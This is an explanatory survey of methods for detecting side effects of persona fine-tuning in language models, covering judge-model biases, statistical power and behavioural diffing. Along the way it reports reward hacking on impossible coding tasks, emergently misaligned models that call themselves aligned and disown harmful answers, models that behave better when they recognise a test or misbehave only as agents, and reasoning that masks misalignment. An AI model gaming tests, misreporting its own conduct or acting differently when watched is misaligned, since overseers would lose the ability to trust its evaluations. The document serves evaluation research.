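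The effect on reward hacking (here, using workarounds to "complete" impossible coding tasks) was much clearer. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on the ten-point scale. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of this rise, so the same model can look honest or dishonest depending on a paragraph in the auditor's instructions.

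A before-and-after comparison needs the same auditor, briefing and judge for both checkpoints. Even then, the auditor reacts to what the target writes, so a warm model and its predecessor get different conversations from the second turn on. Bloom has a setting that avoids this by sending every model the same standalone questions, word for word. It seems sensible to use free conversations to find a side effect and fixed questions to measure it. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom isn't suited to checking objective correctness, so it can't replace the factual questions used in the warmth experiments.

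Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. But the more realistic scenarios placed opportunities for misbehaviour later and less conspicuously, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test may therefore not mean that the model is safer.

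### Eleven personas scored on eleven value systems

*Side Effects of Character Training* used model judges to look for side effects in 11 personas of Qwen 2.5 7B from Open Character Training. The judges scored each persona on all 11 of the project's constitutions, the written lists of criteria that define the personas. The "loving" model, for example, was scored on lovingness and also on sycophancy, sarcasm, goodness and misalignment. Of the 121 scores, the 11 that rate a model on its own constitution show whether the training worked, and the other 110 show side effects.

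The scores come from a method called *EigenBench* (2025). A program picks one model at random as judge, two others as contestants, and a moral dilemma from a fixed collection. The contestants respond to the dilemma without seeing the constitution. The judge isn't told which model wrote which response. It comments on how well each response fits the constitution, then picks a winner or declares a tie.

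To turn these verdicts into scores, the simplest version of the underlying statistical model gives each contestant a strength $s$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

Fitting this to many verdicts yields the strengths. EigenBench extends the model to allow ties and to let judges differ in what they reward. From the fit it builds a table $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the share of its trust that judge $i$ gives to model $j$, so each row adds up to 1. The overall shares $t$ then solve

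$$t = tT,\qquad \sum_j t_j = 1$$

The verdicts of a judge count for more if the judge itself has a high share. For $N$ models, the Elo score, named after the rating system used in chess, is

$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

Suppose there are two models, A and B. A gives 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to B, while B gives 70% to A and 30% to itself. Solving the equation gives A a share of 0.64 and B a share of 0.36, which correspond to Elo scores of about 1,542 and 1,445. A model with an average share gets 1,500.

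*Side Effects of Character Training* reports each score as a gain or loss relative to the starting checkpoint. These are the main results:

| Trained persona | Constitution used for scoring | Elo change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | Its own | +156 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 |
| Humour | Humour | +226 |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 |
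| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 |

A gain of 156 points means a model's share of trust is about 2.5 times the starting checkpoint's, so the training mostly worked. It also had more surprising side effects. All ten other personas, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score, and the sarcastic model scored higher on misalignment than the model trained to be misaligned.

The manuscript attributes the goodness losses to saturation, meaning that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so further training in almost any direction moves it away from that. This is plausible, but the experiment has no control model, so some of the loss may come from further training itself, regardless of its content.

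The loving model's loss may also be partly due to how "loving" and "goodness" are defined. Most of the 15 goodness criteria concern harm and human welfare, but one favours honesty even when the truth is hard to hear. The loving constitution favours answers that avoid harshness and judgement, so a model that follows it may sometimes break that criterion. This would resemble the problem Ibrahim and colleagues reported in warm models, but a single goodness score can't show whether reduced honesty caused the loss.

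The sarcasm result needs more caution, because the judges seem to have taken irony literally. In one dilemma, another AI offers to help keep city officials from noticing the model's growing control over traffic signals. The sarcastic model replied "Oh yes!" and then mocked the idea of becoming an "autonomous traffic dictator". Most readers would take this as criticism of the plan, but the judge treated it as support for concealment. In another case, the sarcastic model suggested that its creator install a fail-safe, and the judge called this deflecting responsibility.

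These few examples can't show how much of the 140 points comes from misreading. When the sarcasm came from a system prompt rather than training, the judges recognised it as a performance and the link with misalignment disappeared. But three larger Qwen models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice also scored higher on sarcasm, without being trained to be sarcastic. The judges may be responding to something that sarcastic and harmful answers share, such as callousness. A user could also miss the irony, so a sarcastic answer to a serious question may do harm.

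Another problem is that the judges came from the models being tested: the 11 personas, the starting checkpoint, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So 12 of the 15 possible judges were versions of one small model, and most of those had a persona. EigenBench also gives more weight to judges that score well on the constitution being tested. For misalignment, this gives the most weight to the models that seem most misaligned, and the manuscript suggests that equal weights might work better there.

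The judges' written comments sometimes contradict themselves. One judge, grading how well a cautious, transparent answer fitted the misalignment constitution, first wrote that it fitted well, then went through the criteria and wrote that it met none of them.

The results also come from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one collection of dilemmas, most of them about an AI that could deceive its operators or exceed its authority. They provide little evidence of how a loving model treats a user who is sad and mistaken. The main table uses checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, so the finished personas may differ. The table is most useful as a list of side effects to investigate, and the loving model's lower goodness score is among the first to check.

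### Asking the model about itself

Kaplan rejects the much easier method of asking a model whether it has become more sycophantic, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself. Experiments support this objection, though self-reports have some value.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on each of six kinds of harmful data, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and had GPT-4o mini rate the answers. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more, repeating this 150 times.

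| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The last three models called themselves aligned every time, although two of them gave harmful answers about as often as the models that admitted doing so. They also disowned their worst answers. For example, when the insecure-code model had to choose between its own answer and a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% when it was harmful.

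A rating scale did better than the forced choice. When the three models rated their own misalignment from 0 to 1, they gave themselves 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. This fits *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment across 15 models. A shift in a model's self-ratings is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing has changed, and the answer can depend on how the tester asks.

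Self-reports may be even less reliable after persona fine-tuning. In the second stage of Open Character Training, the model learns from its own descriptions of its character, so its later self-descriptions may only repeat the training data. Under the "remorse" constitution, the model should keep stressing how inadequate its answers are, and a model that learned to do this would confess to errors whether or not it made more of them than before. The 2022 question sets partly share this weakness because they record what a model says it would choose.

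### Settings that a chat test leaves out

Character-trained models can behave quite differently outside chat. One test used ten of the released personas, each trained into three small models. The models worked as agents with simulated tools on tasks that ended in sending an email. A classifier that Maiya and colleagues had built to recognise the personas then labelled each email. Its F1 score, which combines the share of each persona's texts it finds with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.86 to 0.94 on chat answers but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09.

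Much of the persona disappeared, but not all of it. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so part of the drop may come from its difficulty with emails. But the persona was easier to recognise when the same models drafted emails without the agent instructions, so the agent setting seems to account for most of the drop.

The test measured only whether the persona was present, not its side effects. But if warmth fades when a model works as an agent, the errors that come with warmth might fade too, and a chat test would overstate the problem. Chat tests can also understate it. According to Kaplan, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked fine in chat tests but continued to misbehave as an agent.

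The reasoning setting can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of harmful examples. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same checkpoints gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. The study tested harmful data, not a persona, but a developer whose users can switch reasoning off should test a new persona with reasoning on and off.

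### The judge's own taste

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect a change. Kaplan argues that its biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after training. Let $q$ be the true quality of the answers and $b$ the bonus that the judge gives for style. The measured change is then

$$\Delta = (q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}})+(b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}})$$

If training doesn't change the style, the second bracket is zero. Persona fine-tuning changes the style on purpose, so the judge's preference for some styles can be mistaken for a change in quality, or hide one.

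*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists several biases that would matter here. A judge may respond to emotional tone, or favour answers that are longer, flatter the user or sound confident rather than hedged. A judge that favours flattery would tend to miss an increase in sycophancy, and one that favours confidence would tend to miss a loss of hedging.

Researchers have measured judge models' preference for formatting better than their preference for warmth. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judge models compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was much closer to neutral. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average, in a sample of 30 pairs. The order of the answers, a well-known source of bias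 in older judges, made almost no difference. A persona that adds or removes lists could therefore do much better or worse with most of these judges, even if the substance of its answers stays the same.

There is less evidence on warmth itself. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 model judges and seven people compared two answers. Both groups judged one answer warmer and the other more direct. The models preferred the warmer answer by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the more direct one by 4 to 3. This is a single case with a narrow human majority, and the warmer answer was cut short in the dataset, so it shows only that model judges and people can disagree in this way.

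Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges.

Judges also tend to favour their own writing, and rewriting the answers before grading reduces this. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 put the answers from both models being compared into the same style. With an "attractive" style, the measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of the 70B version from 3.3% to 1.4%. With a humorous style, that of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some bias remained, perhaps because judges also recognise the content. Self-preference could matter in the warmth experiments, where GPT-4o both wrote the warm training answers and graded the results. If GPT-4o was lenient toward prose like its own, the true increase in errors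 would be larger than reported.

For persona fine-tuning, the natural way to apply this remedy is to rewrite both checkpoints' answers in plain prose before the judge sees them. This should work well for factual claims, and it would help with irony if the rewriting model understands it. It works badly when the side effect is in the wording, because a rewrite could turn a warm but vague correction into a clear one, or remove the hedges that a calibration test is meant to count. A person would need to check that the rewritten answers still make the same claims.

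A developer can also directly measure how much style affects the judge's scores. The judge scores the starting checkpoint's answers twice, once as they are and once after another model has rewritten them in the persona's style without changing the facts. Any difference in the scores comes from the style or from mistakes in the rewriting. If the average sycophancy scores are 2.0 for the original answers, 2.6 for the warm rewrites and 3.1 for the persona checkpoint's answers, then the warm style accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.1-point rise, leaving 0.5 to explain. Ibrahim and colleagues already have original training answers and warm rewrites that would suit this test.

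Averaging the grades of several judges removes their individual biases but not the ones they share, and four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* favored markdown. Narrow criteria probably help more than extra judges. "Did the answer withdraw the unverifiable claim?" leaves less room for bias than "Which answer is better?" Testers who compare a judge's grades with their own should also report the agreement separately for each checkpoint, which the preprint on warmth training did not do.

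## How small a change a test can detect

Even with a fair judge, two checkpoints may score differently only because the same model's score can vary between runs. A test with too few questions can also miss a real change, so a report of "no change" means little unless it gives the size of the change the test could have missed.

### Why an unchanged model gives different scores

Chat products usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers vary. Testers often set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token, but the runs can still differ. Computers round intermediate results, so $(a+b)+c$ may not exactly equal $a+(b+c)$, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the system processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, which may change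 the rest of the answer. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on 25,282 benchmark questions at temperature zero. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong, and changing the software or the processors flipped 2.4 to 2.8%. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 percentage points, but accuracy on one of the six benchmarks rose by 0.53 points when the processor changed. Reasoning models can vary much more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran each model on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences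 of up to 9% from it.

Scores also depend on which questions the tester happened to choose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_x\bigl(\operatorname{Var}[A\mid x]\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is the mark for an answer and $x$ is the question. The first term comes from questions differing in difficulty, and the second from the model answering the same question differently each time. Rerunning a test reveals only the second term. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, those scores aren't reliable evidence that the second model is better, even if both models always repeat their answers, because a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

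### Comparing question by question

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after persona fine-tuning. If 80 answers change from right to wrong and 50 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

A developer who has only the two averages would divide the fall by its standard error:

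$$z=\frac{0.80-0.77}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{1000}}}\approx1.6$$

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the formula assumes that the checkpoints answered different sets of questions, so it allows for the possibility that one set was harder. Both checkpoints answered the same questions, which makes a paired comparison possible. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the answers that changed:

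$$z=\frac{80-50}{\sqrt{80+50}}\approx2.6$$

If training made gains and losses equally likely, the 130 changes would split like coin tosses, with about 65 losses and a standard deviation of 5.7. The 80 observed losses are 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 65. The fall is therefore statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2 points.

The same reasoning gives the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

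$$\delta\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that change and $N$ the number of questions. With 13% of answers changing, 1,000 questions can detect a change of 3.2 points, so even this test would miss a real three-point fall about a quarter of the time. With 100 questions the limit is about 10 points, and detecting a one-point change would take about 10,000 questions. The 125 conspiracy questions in the warmth experiments could detect only a change of about 9 points at this rate of flips.

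With a paired test on all 25,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama 8B (p = 0.00002). They also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points in a 70B model on 20,282 questions, but the evidence for it is much weaker (p = 0.025). They flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which could in principle raise the false alarm rate to 15%.

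Their results also make flips harder to use as a warning sign. Two compressed versions of Llama 8B flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of answers, but only the second lost accuracy. A developer who counts flips should therefore rerun the starting checkpoint to see how many occur without training, and test whether more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores can make a test more sensitive without new questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference between typical models is 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 for a paired one. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce it to between 2 and 4. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference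 from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, so each additional repeat helps less.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions whose result never changes. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions always got the same mark. Removing them nearly halved the test but kept 86% and 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Dropping such questions seems riskier for persona fine-tuning, which may change answers the starting checkpoint always got right, such as its correction of a user's false belief.

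### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

For rare behaviour, a test may find no cases at all. If the behaviour occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero cases in $n$ trials is still compatible with a rate of about $3/n$. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 harmful election requests safely, but that result didn't rule out a 1% failure rate on such requests. A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 requests is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

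*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a clinical trial. A judge model that misses harmful answers weakens the bound. If it catches only 77% of them, finding zero cases in 300 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.3%.

A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how probable a clean result is under two possible failure rates. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence about whether training has doubled the rate of a very rare failure.

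Small rates are also hard to compare when both checkpoints produce some misaligned replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### One question in several wordings

A question's wording can also affect whether a model gets it right. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 1,500 benchmark problems, with an average of about 20 versions of each, while keeping the correct answers the same, and tested eight models at temperature zero. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but it solved every version of only 38.2% of them.

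The second figure is a strict measure, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to fail. No person checked the rewordings or the grading. Some of the failures probably have little to do with meaning, since adding whitespace alone made 11.7% of the models' correct answers wrong. Still, a single wording can make one of two checkpoints look better by chance. One rewording per problem revealed only 30% of the changes found with the full set, while ten revealed 93%. Testers should use the same wordings for both checkpoints.

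### Checking a test against itself

Kaplan's October 2026 study applies several of these precautions. One set of 30 questions about self-interest tests whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require. A second set of 30 tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question has six wordings, so each of these sets has 180 prompts. A third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in one wording each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each reply as aligned or not.

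Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, pairing a chosen share with subtly harmful answers and the rest with correct ones. The control for each model was the version trained only on correct answers. This choice of control mattered because training on correct answers alone made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and 31 in Qwen with reasoning off.

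Each model version answered every prompt twice, which showed how far scores moved when nothing had changed. Self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between the two runs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Most of this noise came from the models being tested. When the Llama judge relabelled 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Across six comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better judge would. These figures cover only random error, not a judge's bias toward a warm style.

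The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so 180 prompts carry less information than 180 separate questions. Kaplan therefore calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by up to a factor of three.

The table shows the smallest change, in percentage points, that each set would detect 80% of the time.

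| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful data against control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful data against control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, control against unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Qwen with reasoning gave the aligned answer to about 95% of self-interest prompts, compared with about 63% for Llama. Qwen's answers therefore varied less, so small drops were easier to detect. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions, and Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The smallest drop on the self-interest prompts that the study reports detecting was about 4 points.

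Kaplan also gives a bound for each result of "no change". With reasoning off, Qwen's self-interest score after training on 25% harmful data was 4.7 points below the control's. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 90% interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result doesn't rule out a large fall. With reasoning on and 75% harmful data, the score fell by 1.2 points and the interval stayed within 3 points of zero. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the two versions ran on different server instances, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances.

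### A change confined to a few traits

Kaplan's preliminary run used 47 questions in 282 wordings. Training only on harmful advice lowered Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, although the second fall was borderline. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so it did not reveal the shifts in these two of the seven traits.

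If the seven traits counted equally, these two falls would lower the overall score by

$$\frac{18+16}{7}\approx4.9\text{ points}$$

Small gains elsewhere, whether real or due to chance, would explain why the score fell by less than 4.9 points. Even a drop of the full 4.9 points would have been hard to detect, because the interval extended about 5 points either side of the estimate.

Scoring each trait separately avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Among the 110 side-effect scores in the study of 11 personas, five or six would cross that threshold by chance if the training had no side effects. A developer can use a stricter threshold or, as Kaplan did, write new questions for the suspicious traits and retest them. Self-interest fell by 12 points in the new test, compared with 18 in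 the first. Some shrinkage is normal because the largest of several noisy results is often exaggerated by chance.

### What reasoning hid

Kaplan's main finding is that reasoning hid most of the change in Qwen's answers. Comparing the same checkpoints with reasoning on and off shows this most clearly. In the table, the self-interest rows give the difference from the control in percentage points. The activation row gives the shift in a measurement of "power-seeking" taken from the model's internal activations, as a percentage of the shift after fully harmful training.

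| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Activation reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

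At 75% harmful data, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a checkpoint that was 30 points worse with reasoning off. The model's activations had already moved most of the way. But training on correct advice alone had shifted the same activation measurement about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model more self-interested. The measurement can therefore show that a checkpoint has changed, but developers need a control model to tell whether the change is harmful.

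A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful data, self-interest fell by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to reduce the drop, though by less and with more uncertainty. The model doesn't appear to have been concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

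One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Scores near the top of the scale also leave less room for differences, but this can't explain a 30-point gap.

A developer should test with reasoning on and off, and report how much reasoning the test allowed and how it treated unfinished replies. Kaplan's main experiments discarded replies that ran out of tokens and repeated the question. This may have hidden some of the change, because replies with the longest reasoning seemed to have worse answers.

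The evidence comes from one author's study, which used two small models and only chat questions, and trained most versions once. Only Qwen could reason, so the comparison between reasoning on and off comes from one model. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a persona. But if the lack of reasoning in the training data caused the masking, persona fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers could cause it too.

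### Models that recognise a test

Adding questions to a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Models may recognise fewer tests when they aren't asked to look for them.

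Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested won't settle the question, because models can recognise a test without saying so, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses.

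Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, added different framings to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 open models. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests and 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader. They treat this as evidence that recognising a test affects safety. However, compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real, so the added sentences may simply have made the models more careful. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect when a judge model scored the responses, but only one did when they were scored by keyword search.

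Both judge models rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 for how much they looked like tests. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests didn't change more or less than answers to the others. This is some reassurance about accidental changes, though it wouldn't rule out a model that deliberately behaves well in tests.

A before-and-after comparison cancels out the effect of recognising the test only if both checkpoints recognise it equally well and change their behaviour in the same way when they do. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised AUROC for recognising tests by 0.05 to 0.17 within model families, so further training might change it too. A developer can check by asking both checkpoints to distinguish test prompts from real user messages in the same mixed set. If the persona checkpoint does this much better or worse than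 the original, some of the change in its other scores may come from the difference in recognition.

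## Comparing two checkpoints' answers without a prior hypothesis

Behavioural diffing compares two checkpoints' replies to the same prompts and looks for differences that nobody specified in advance, whereas targeted tests start from a behaviour that somebody has already named. Diffing might therefore catch oddities such as OpenAI's goblin metaphors. Language models do most of the reading, because a person can't closely compare thousands of pairs of replies.

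### From paired answers to hypotheses

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this kind of comparison to explain why users like some chatbots more than their benchmark scores would suggest. GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and proposed axes on which they differed, such as "formal to friendly". Two judge models then placed new pairs on each axis, and the researchers dropped axes on which the judges barely agreed or the chatbots barely differed. Llama 3 70B was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A simple classifier using these axes correctly identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time.

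Kempf and colleagues adapted the method and tried it on fine-tuned models. Their version has five steps:

1. Both checkpoints answer the same 1,000 prompts, which come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which answer shows each one more strongly.
3. A program groups similar descriptions into clusters. It first replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together.
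4. A language model condenses each cluster into one testable hypothesis, such as "gives short and concise answers". The hypothesis names the checkpoint that most of the descriptions pointed to, and the program discards clusters with a majority below 65%.
5. A judge model checks every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It sees the two answers in random order, doesn't know which checkpoint the hypothesis names, and picks one answer or neither.

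Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the checkpoint that the hypothesis names on prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the other one and 0 if it picks neither. Over $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

$$f=\frac{|\{i: J_i\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad a=\frac{|\{i: J_i=1\}|}{|\{i: J_i\neq 0\}|}$$

Frequency ($f$) measures how often the behaviour separates the two answers, and accuracy ($a$) measures how often it then points to the expected checkpoint. Earlier work used only the net difference, which equals $f(2a-1)$. A behaviour that separates the answers on 10% of prompts and always points to the expected checkpoint has a net difference of 10 points, but so does one that separates them on every prompt and points to the expected checkpoint 55% of the time. A developer needs both numbers to distinguish these cases, because the first could be a rare and dangerous habit and the second a faint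 stylistic tendency.

### Reading the answers with a sparse autoencoder

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the model that lists differences with a count of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. For the activations $x$ at one token, it computes

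$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training makes $\hat x$ resemble $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Because $z$ is much longer than $x$ and only a few entries are active at once, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable feature of the text, such as mentions of dogs.

The autoencoder belongs to a separate "reader" model, which processes the answers of both models under comparison, so the method works even if a developer can't access those models' internals. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with about 61,500 labelled features. They counted how many of each model's answers activated each feature, took the features with the largest gaps, and had a language model turn them into hypotheses. This cost less than having a language model read every pair of answers.

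One of their comparisons showed a side effect of fine-tuning. LLaVA-Next is a version of the chatbot Vicuna trained further to handle images. On ordinary text prompts, it used sarcastic language 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna, and stray words such as "nobody" 8.6 points more often. In one case it politely declined a sexual request and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

The method can find only differences for which the autoencoder has a feature. Jiang and colleagues note that Goodfire, the company that made their autoencoder, had removed many of the features related to harm. The method could therefore miss harmful side effects. An answer's meaning can also depend on the prompt. "Yes, you should do it" is harmful advice after "Should I hurt my friend?" but not after "Should I help my friend?", so Kempf and colleagues gave the reader model the prompt as well as the answer.

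### What the search found in three comparisons

Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on three pairs of models. The first pair was Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The second was Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview. The table shows some of the hypotheses produced by the language-model method. The net difference is calculated from the other two columns.

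| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 points |
| Fine-tuned Qwen states false or unsupported facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 points |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 points |
| Fine-tuned Gemma gives shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% | 78.5 points |
| Fine-tuned Gemma states false or inconsistent facts | 26.5% | 72.0% | 11.7 points |
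| Gemini preview uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 points |

The harmful-advice hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 test prompts. If the two checkpoints had been equally likely to give such advice, the chance of the judge picking the fine-tuned model all 17 times would be about 1 in 130,000. The autoencoder method found the same problem but described it more broadly, as advice that is counter-intuitive or potentially harmful and often overconfident. This broader hypothesis had a frequency of 17.2%, five times as high, so the frequency depends on the wording of the hypothesis as well as on the model.

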